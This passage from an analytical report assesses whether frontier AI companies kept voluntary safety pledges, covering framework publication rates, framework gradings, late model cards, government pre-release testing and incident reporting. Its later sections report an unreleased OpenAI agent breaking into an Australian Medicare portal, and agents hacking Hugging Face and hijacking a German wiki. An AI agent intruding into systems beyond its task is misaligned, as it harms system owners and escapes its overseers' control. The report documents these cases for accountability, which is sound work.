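Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a yes in every column. A "no" in the last two columns is much weaker evidence of a company's position than Meta's refusal of the Code, for which Meta gave reasons. A company may have objected to the wording, wanted more time or never received an invitation. Mistral AI, as a French company, was unlikely to be invited to a White House dinner. The Paris Call remains open, so companies that have not signed it may still do so.

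Google did not sign the Paris Call, but less than a month later it was among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that a British nonprofit drafted. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* also names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft as signatories. Google's absence from the Paris Call was therefore not due to a general objection to signing safety pledges.

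Of the two newer pledges, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed the short American accord but not the European declaration. The accord states no mechanism for holding a company liable. This pattern is consistent with some companies preferring promises that demand little of them, but equally consistent with a preference for dealing with their own government.

### Is selective signing honest?

On a favourable reading, selective signing makes pledges more believable. If a company signs only what it intends to do, outsiders can tell which commitments it means to keep, and signing everything for appearances would mislead them. On a critical reading, selective signing lets a company gain the reputation of a signatory while accepting only some of the obligations, because few people will check which chapters it signed.

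xAI's conduct when it signed supports the favourable reading. It named the chapter it would join, criticised the rest in public and did not claim to have accepted the whole Code. The Commission's page states the limit directly below the list of full signatories. The regulator gives xAI no extra credit either, since the easier route to compliance covers only the chapter it signed.

Some press reports gave xAI credit for more than it had signed. MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) listed xAI as an initial signatory alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and its summary didn't mention the missing chapters. Bertuzzi's summary, published the same morning, also included xAI among the developers that had "signed on". Reuters and Euronews both mentioned the single chapter. Two short summaries are weak evidence that xAI gained much from the confusion, and no evidence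 that it tried to. But they show how quickly writers drop the qualification when they condense the list into a sentence.

Even on the favourable reading, a company that commits only to what it was already doing is signing honestly but not changing its behaviour. Meta's decision on the labelling code may be an example, since the company had announced its approach to labelling more than two years earlier. Such a pledge could still have some value, because it makes the practice harder to abandon unnoticed.

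Counting signatures to the EU Code by chapter easily addresses the critics' concern. xAI then counts as a signatory to the safety chapter but not to the transparency and copyright chapters, and nobody has to decide whether it "signed the Code". The Seoul signatories can't be sorted this way, because Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies all signed the same eight paragraphs as Anthropic and Google, and the list doesn't show any reservations they had at the time.

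## Whether the promised safety frameworks were published, and what they contain

All 20 Seoul signatories accepted the same eight paragraphs. The original 16 had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Ten of them published one by the summit or within weeks of it, although one was only a draft. The other six had published either nothing or documents that may not count as frameworks.

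### Who published, and when

Some signatories published their frameworks early. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues counted four companies that had published a framework and another 13 that had promised one at Seoul. Since there were 16 signatories at the time, three of the four must also have been signatories. The fourth was probably Magic, which joined the commitments the following February.

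The number then rose quickly. Shortly after the summit, METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven companies. These were Magic and ten original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia was not yet on the list, but it must have published its framework soon afterwards, because METR counted twelve frameworks in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements*.

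xAI is the doubtful case among the ten. It released a draft in February and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version, which it missed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version is dated 20 August, more than six months after the summit. METR counted the draft as published, which seems fair, since anyone could read it. An assessor who wanted a finished policy would put the number of original signatories that met the deadline at nine at most.

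No other signatory is known to have published a framework since March 2025. In December, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve companies as having frameworks and six signatories as having none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It listed IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on phones and similar devices.

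Stelling and colleagues named the same six companies in a version of their study revised in February 2026 or later. The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, found no public framework from Mistral AI or Zhipu as of 3 June 2026. Any of the other four companies could have published one since the last check.

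The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in December that Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, but the company still had no published framework six months later. Zhipu has also signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments, under which companies are to define "realistic safety risk baselines". These baselines resemble the Seoul thresholds, but a pledge to define them does not count as publishing them.

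Companies that published on time have often revised their frameworks since. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, according to METR. Most companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks have published nothing.

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker checked whether the original signatories met the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions the tracker in its account of the deadline. The Midas Project judged that ten companies had fallen short. Going by METR's list, at most six of them lacked a framework for severe risks, so at least four must have published an inadequate one. Meta and xAI were among those that did. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

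### Calculating the compliance rate

The rate depends on two choices: whether to count the four late signatories, and whether to accept the documents from IBM and Samsung.

| What counts as a framework | Original 16 signatories | All 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve on METR's main list | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (60%) |
| Those and Samsung's on-device framework | 11 (69%) | 13 (65%) |
| Those, Samsung's framework and IBM's summary | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |

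METR and Stelling and colleagues both count twelve companies with frameworks, but only ten of those were among the 16 companies that signed at Seoul. The other two are Magic and Nvidia, so it is a mistake to infer from these counts that 12 of the 16 complied. "12 of 16" is correct only for a different twelve, made up of the ten original signatories plus IBM and Samsung.

There is less reason to count IBM's document than Samsung's, because METR describes it as a summary of existing practices rather than a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a document called a safety framework, but models small enough to run on a phone are unlikely to be the frontier models that the Seoul text covers. The strict figures, 62.5% for the companies that signed at Seoul and 60% for the whole group, are therefore better.

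Studies also differ on how many companies failed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the 20, whereas Stelling and colleagues name six. Both accept the same number of frameworks, and the difference of two equals the number of companies that METR lists separately.

Eight of the 20 signatories (40%) have not published a framework, and most of those eight are based outside the United States. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published one (82%), compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (33%). None of the three Chinese signatories has done so. With so few companies, the pattern could have several causes, and a company's home country alone doesn't determine whether it publishes. Of the two signatories from the United Arab Emirates, G42 has published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute has not.

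Some of the eight companies may not have published frameworks because they have no frontier models, but smaller developers such as Magic, Naver and Cohere did publish them. That explanation is weakest for Zhipu, because the Future of Life Institute included it in an index of companies chosen mainly for how capable their models were.

A California law passed in September 2025, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A new framework from an American company is therefore no longer good evidence that the company is keeping a voluntary promise, but the first twelve frameworks still are, because they all appeared before the law passed.

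### What the twelve frameworks include

Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the Seoul promise, because the framework is also supposed to cover the matters in the numbered paragraphs. METR's *Common Elements* (December 2025 edition) checked the twelve frameworks for nine features. The next table matches eight of these features to the Seoul paragraphs they fit best. All twelve frameworks had the ninth, a process for updating the framework.

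| Seoul paragraph | Feature | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | How often the company evaluates models | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| I | Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| II | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| III | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| III | Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
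| IV | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| IV | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| VI and VIII | Internal or external accountability | 12 | None |

Six frameworks have all nine features: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's lacks only a condition for halting development. If a framework had to contain every feature to count, the compliance rate would fall from 60% to 30% among all signatories, and from 62.5% to 37.5% among the original 16.

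METR's count is generous in one respect, because it records only whether a feature is present. It found that nine frameworks cover, at least in some way, how often the company evaluates its models. But Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks on the same subject and gave seven of the twelve 10% or less. At least four companies therefore address the timing of evaluations by METR's standard but commit to little.

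### Grading the frameworks

In a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded each framework on 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three headings and another for governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

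The next table puts their overall scores beside the number of METR's nine features that each framework contains.

| Company | METR's features (out of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
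| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Roughly the same frameworks are thin on both measures. The measures differ on the fuller frameworks, since the six with every feature score anywhere from 18% to 34%. A hypothetical company that matched the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting provisions from one another's frameworks.

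The scoring criteria describe good practice in industries with decades of experience, and many go beyond the Seoul text. For example, a company loses marks if it has no executive in charge of risk, although paragraph VI requires only that it assign roles and responsibilities. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company has kept 18% of its Seoul promise. The scores are better evidence of how the frameworks compare with one another than of whether each is adequate.

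The study discloses that SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, having contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. Leaving G42 out wouldn't change the median, but it would lower the 54%, because G42 has by far the highest score on some governance criteria, such as having a management committee for risk.

The study grades the wording of each framework rather than the company's conduct, so a careful company with a short framework can score lower than a careless one with a long framework. This explains why its ranking differs from others. For instance, it puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also looks at model cards and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

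### Thresholds and safeguards

Most of the thresholds required under paragraph II are qualitative. Anthropic's May 2025 policy sets one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date makes OpenAI's threshold a little firmer, because the baseline doesn't shift as other AI tools improve. But neither company specifies how much help is significant or meaningful.

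Even the companies that put a number on severe harm use very different figures. The Future of Life Institute quotes xAI's figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's financial figure is at least a hundred times higher. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster would call for very different precautions, so the figures alone don't define an intolerable level of risk.

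xAI comes closest to thresholds that an outsider could check. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that it developed with the nonprofit SecureBio. For loss of control, it requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure. A model could therefore lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. A precise threshold can be easy to check and still be far too lenient.

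The biology figure also measures the safeguards rather than the model, because a model may know how to make a weapon but refuse to explain it. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for setting measurable standards that safeguards must meet, though xAI's one-in-20 figure is arguably such a standard. Their criticism still holds for the other companies, none of which states, for example, what share of attempts to bypass its safeguards may succeed.

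Under paragraph III, companies promised to explain how they would choose and apply safeguards. Their explanations vary most on how they protect model weights. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to this and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Naver does not mention the subject. In its framework of early 2025, Meta promises security for its most dangerous models only as far as is "commercially practicable", which allows it to reject a measure as too expensive.

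Safeguards against misuse vary less between companies, but few companies firmly commit to them. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for highly capable models without promising to use any particular one. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI name measures such as refusing harmful requests, but don't specify which apply at each level of capability. No company shows that its measures would be enough to keep the risk below its threshold. For models that might escape human control, the median score for safeguards was 6%, which may reflect a lack of reliable methods as much as a lack of commitment.

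### Halting, governance and outsiders

Signatories promised under paragraph IV not to "develop or deploy" a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. By METR's count, eleven of the twelve frameworks include a condition for halting development, deployment or both, and Cohere's doesn't. The conditions in Amazon's, Naver's and xAI's frameworks cover only deployment. A company that halts only deployment could keep training a dangerous model and using it internally.

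Magic's and Nvidia's frameworks cover only development. Naver's and Nvidia's frameworks include conditions for halting but no capability thresholds, so a reader can't tell in advance what would trigger a halt.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score for halting, 50%, and each lost marks for a different reason. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic was firmer about pausing training than about deployment. Meta's promise applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply to a dangerous model that was no worse than a competitor's. xAI said it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Giving xAI a joint top score for that is generous, and METR did not count xAI's framework as having any condition for halting development.

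These scores apply to the frameworks in force when SaferAI assessed them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions, and the Future of Life Institute says all three have weakened their promises to pause.

On governance, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But seven scored 10% or less for naming who is responsible for each risk, although paragraph VI requires something close to this. Microsoft did best, naming senior executives who have authority over risk decisions. The frameworks of seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did not include an internal audit of risk management.

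Paragraph VIII is easier to satisfy, because companies need only explain how outsiders take part, if they do. G42 promised a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept risks low. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI say they may involve outside experts, which satisfies the loosest reading of paragraph VIII but gives the public little assurance. No company promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

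### A detailed framework and a thin one

OpenAI's and Cohere's published frameworks differ greatly. OpenAI's sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. One of OpenAI's examples of a High capability is carrying out a complete cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. If tests find that a new model can do this, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

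The framework also sets out who decides. OpenAI staff put the test results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses the model's capabilities and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and the board can reverse it. The leaders may also decide without the committee, which is the weak point of the process. Even so, a reader knows what should happen to the model in the example and could later ask whether it did.

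Cohere's framework also covers malicious software, but it has no capability threshold and no condition for holding back a release. It lists safeguards that Cohere uses, but not what test result would require more of them. Whether to add safeguards or hold back a model would therefore be left almost entirely to Cohere's judgment at the time.

Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere their top score for deciding which risks to deal with first, because it rates the likelihood and severity of each harm. Cohere is also one of the few companies to explain why it leaves some risks out. It considers research on whether AI could replicate itself or help with nuclear weapons too immature to rely on. Its framework concentrates on more immediate problems, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination.

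Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework but not its promises on thresholds and halting. Counting published frameworks therefore doesn't distinguish it from OpenAI. The Seoul text doesn't exempt companies from setting thresholds if they find the evidence on severe risks weak. Cohere's approach is still defensible for a company whose customers are mostly businesses, and it may serve them better than a plan for a remote catastrophe.

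### Could Mistral AI have a private framework?

Mistral AI was an original Seoul signatory and has signed the EU Code in full, including the safety and security chapter, which also requires a framework. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories must document how they comply in a framework similar to those companies had already published, and in a report on each model. It would be surprising if Mistral had accepted this duty in two pledges and written nothing.

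The two pledges differ on who can read the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that the Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides for publishing only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore have given the AI Office a complete framework that the public has never seen.

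Mistral may also have no such document. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so a signatory without such a model has nothing to supply. Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which included questions about safety frameworks. The Institute's reviewers gave it an F for safety frameworks, but they were judging public evidence, so they couldn't have given credit for a private document.

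A private framework would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, because Mistral promised to publish one. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold sensitive details, but the company can still publish the rest, as other signatories that compete with Mistral have done. If Mistral already has a framework for the AI Office, it could keep its Seoul promise with little effort by releasing a redacted version.

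IBM has also signed both pledges without publishing a framework for severe risks, although it may have no model that the safety chapter covers. The other six companies that signed both in full (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all published one by March 2025, four months before the Code was finished, so the Code can't be the reason they published.

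## Whether pledges are kept when models are released

Outsiders mostly learn whether a company follows its published framework when it releases a new model. Within weeks, they can see whether the company has reported its safety tests, and sometimes whether a government institute had access to the model before its release. Other failures become known much later, after a model has done something harmful and the company has had to decide whom to tell.

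### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying the model beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google published no model card. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results in a model card when the model went into full production.

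The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The document also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, called the delay a "failure to honour" the promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, set a timetable for safety reports, and name all outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind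 replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outsiders had tested the model.

The case against Google is stronger under the national White House pledge than under the Seoul text that the letter cited. Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope, and Google's own benchmark claims support this. The pledge makes no exception for experimental models, but it sets no deadline for the report, so the fairest verdict is that Google kept this promise late. The delay mattered because people used the model for the first three weeks without any published account of its risks.

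Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on how they are interpreted. Neither the best practices in the opening statement nor paragraph VII sets a deadline for public reporting or clearly asks for a separate report on each model. The complaint about unnamed testers is also weakened by unclear wording. The parliamentarians read paragraph VIII, which covers how outsiders take part, as requiring names, but Google could argue that mentioning outside testers was enough. About five months after the release, Google told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

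Delaying a card can be reasonable during a small trial. If a company gives an unfinished model to a few thousand testers and then changes it, a card written at the start would describe a model that no longer exists. This reasoning hardly applies to a model that every free user could open. Accepting it there would let any company postpone its safety report by calling a release an experiment, since the company also decides when the experiment ends.

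### Other late and missing reports

Google was not unusual in 2025. The next table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with two OpenAI releases and one from xAI.

| Release | Safety report | Company's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, February 2025 | 22 days later | It had tested the tool rigorously | Late |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 | The release was experimental | Late, with a dispute over when deployment begins |
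| OpenAI GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model | Dispute over which models the pledges cover |
| xAI Grok 4, July 2025 | Card dated about six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had run the tests | Late |

OpenAI took as long as Google to publish a report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but no group of parliamentarians wrote to OpenAI about it. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. The amount of criticism a company receives is therefore not a reliable measure of how late it published its report.

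It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke its pledge with GPT-4.1, which it released without a report. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks. This argument is reasonable under the Seoul definition, and if it is right, OpenAI broke no promise. The case also shows how a company can use the definition to justify not publishing a report. A model that trails the leaders on many benchmarks may still be dangerous in one area, and without a report outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.1 was.

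TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4. But xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it after that date. In July, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, had said that the company tested the model for dangerous capabilities. His statement addresses the charge that xAI did no testing, but not that it failed to report its testing.

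By August 2025 OpenAI was publishing its reports on time again, including one for GPT-5 on launch day. On-time reports are weaker evidence of voluntary compliance for the main releases of 2026, because California's SB 53 covers these reports as well as frameworks. Since 1 January 2026 it has required frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, which Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under the law. A company might try the "experimental" argument there too, though it would struggle to apply it to a fully public release.

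OpenAI's reporting in 2026 had a different weakness, which was delay. In September the company admitted that it had often waited to disclose misbehaviour by its models until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the system card for a new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Even a system card published on time for a new model can therefore be late in disclosing incidents that involved earlier ones.

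### What a punctual report can leave out

Publishing a model card on time is also a low standard to meet. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini, and safety researchers criticised it too. None of the pledges sets a minimum length for a card or lists tests whose results a company must publish.

A report also does not show how much care went into the tests. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the national pledge, cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said that the company planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. According to the article, OpenAI had rushed its internal testing into one week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The company had promised to test its models before release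 and did test this one, so if the whistleblower's account is accurate, OpenAI kept its promise poorly but did not break it.

Transformer also found something closer to a clear breach. The White House pledge lists a model's ability to copy itself among the things companies should test for, and Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested its models' ability to carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be a precursor to copying themselves, but this is at best a partial substitute. Stein-Perlman could make the charge only because the pledge named a specific test. The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws was vaguer, and he thought that even a scheme excluding many of the flaws in the models would arguably comply.

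More recent evidence also shows companies falling short of their commitments. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a summary of the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, attributes this mainly to uneven depth, specificity and quality in their safety practices. Google DeepMind was in the leading group with Anthropic and OpenAI, despite the Gemini dispute, while xAI and Meta trailed.

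### Testing by governments

The Bletchley statement of November 2023 is still the main international text on government testing. No company promised there to hand over a model before release, but the statement makes developers responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests. It makes governments responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries", and says these evaluations "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The British institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. A UK Government press release described the outcome at Bletchley as an agreement among governments that companies should no longer be solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

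The phrase about countries affects who could expect access. Britain's claim was strongest for the models that DeepMind develops in London. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta develop most of their models in the United States, so under the Bletchley text the US government was to arrange the evaluation of those models, working with allies "as appropriate".

Three developers had reportedly not given the UK institute early access by April 2024. British officials may well have expected access, and companies may have promised it privately. But an American developer could fairly answer that the published statement did not oblige it to go to the UK institute first. The public record therefore doesn't prove a breach, only a disagreement about what the statement meant.

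Access improved later that year. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2025 the US administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the testing continued. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that both institutes tested the model before deployment.

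These are separate arrangements between an institute and a company that don't bind other developers, so early access to a Claude model shows what Anthropic allowed and is no evidence about xAI or Meta. The institutes also need the developers' consent. Peter Kyle, later the British technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

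Gemini 2.5 Pro is an awkward example for Google, because Britain had a better claim to DeepMind's models than to almost any other developer's. Google told TIME that it shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March. When Google DeepMind told the parliamentarians that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5, the statement was true but left out the timing, which mattered most to their charge. An institute that receives a model after its public release can still find dangers and suggest fixes, but it can't advise against the release.

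Whether Google departed from the Bletchley text also depends on what "deployed" means. If deployment begins when the public can use a model, the government test came too late. If it begins at full production, as Doshi's explanation implies, the institute may have had the model in time. The parliamentarians' proposed definition would have settled both disputes. Even under that definition, Google would have fallen short of an expectation it had helped endorse but not broken a specific promise.

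Companies were still making new promises about outside testing in late 2026. Under the Paris Call, companies promise to allow some independent testing, but they choose which models are tested. A company could therefore keep the promise by submitting its less capable models and withholding the one that most needs testing.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Most of the promises about testing and reporting apply when a company deploys a model. In June 2026, however, an unreleased OpenAI model caused harm during an internal test. The model was working as an agent (carrying out tasks on its own) and researching public spending on medicine when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

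The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing past runs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It had begun the review after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September.

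Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the government released to parliament:

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | About 8 weeks | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not notify Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The notice moved from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office |

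A company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, so only the middle period is directly relevant to a promise to share information. That period may have lasted longer than 29 days, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but someone may have noticed it earlier. The first eight weeks raise a separate question about how closely OpenAI was watching its agents.

The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated its impact as low. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, still had reason to call this way of notifying the government "unacceptable", because a company that has broken into a government system can be expected to report it by telephone.

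OpenAI first attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 29 September it published an apology saying that it "should have handled our response better", as quoted in The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

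### Which pledge did the delay break?

OpenAI had probably not pledged to warn the owner of a system that its agent had entered. Most of the pledges it had made mention sharing information, but none clearly required such a warning.

The Seoul signatories committed to "work toward information sharing", without specifying what information, with whom or how soon. Paragraph VII also gave the Australian government no particular claim to information from OpenAI, because OpenAI's home government is the US government. The White House pledge is national and only slightly more specific. Companies agreed to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

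The G7 code comes closest, because one of its eleven actions is to work towards reporting incidents, including to governments. OpenAI had publicly associated itself with the code by submitting its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) to the OECD. The email of 10 September fulfilled this action late. But the code sets no deadline, and its wording is only "work towards", so even a longer delay would be hard to call a breach.

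The EU Code, which OpenAI signed in full, gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the most severe. These deadlines come from the Code's safety and security chapter, although Fortune (2026) attributes them to Article 55 of the AI Act, which only requires a report "without undue delay". They run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a delay of 29 days would exceed all of them. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the victim. It is doubtful whether an unreleased model's access to Australian health statistics is a serious incident under European law. If the Code applied, missing one of its deadlines would be a much clearer breach than anything under the Seoul text.

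It may apply better to the case in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters reported it. It then said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

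That statement is self-serving but largely correct. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

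The lack of a standard doesn't excuse the 29-day delay, because OpenAI could have sent its email sooner without an international agreement. But OpenAI does deserve credit for reporting the breach, which Kwon agreed at the inquiry "might not have been discovered" otherwise. Studies of how well companies share information can count only disclosed incidents, so a company that searches its records and reports what it finds may look worse than one that never searches. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, a number that depends on both how often the agents misbehaved and how thoroughly OpenAI searched.

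### OpenAI's own reporting deadlines

On 16 September 2026, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, which did not include the Medicare breach.

Australian officials noticed the new framework and worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Leaving the breach out of the public reports is therefore easier to defend than the earlier silence towards the government. Publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it can help attackers, whereas telling the owner privately carries little such risk.

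The framework gives OpenAI a more precise standard than any in the Seoul text. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag an incident, and investigators then decide whether OpenAI should disclose it. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, go on a slower track with no fixed timetable.

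A breach like the one in Australia would most likely go on the slower track. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, but OpenAI could still delay telling the public indefinitely without violating its framework.

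## How companies change or drop a pledge

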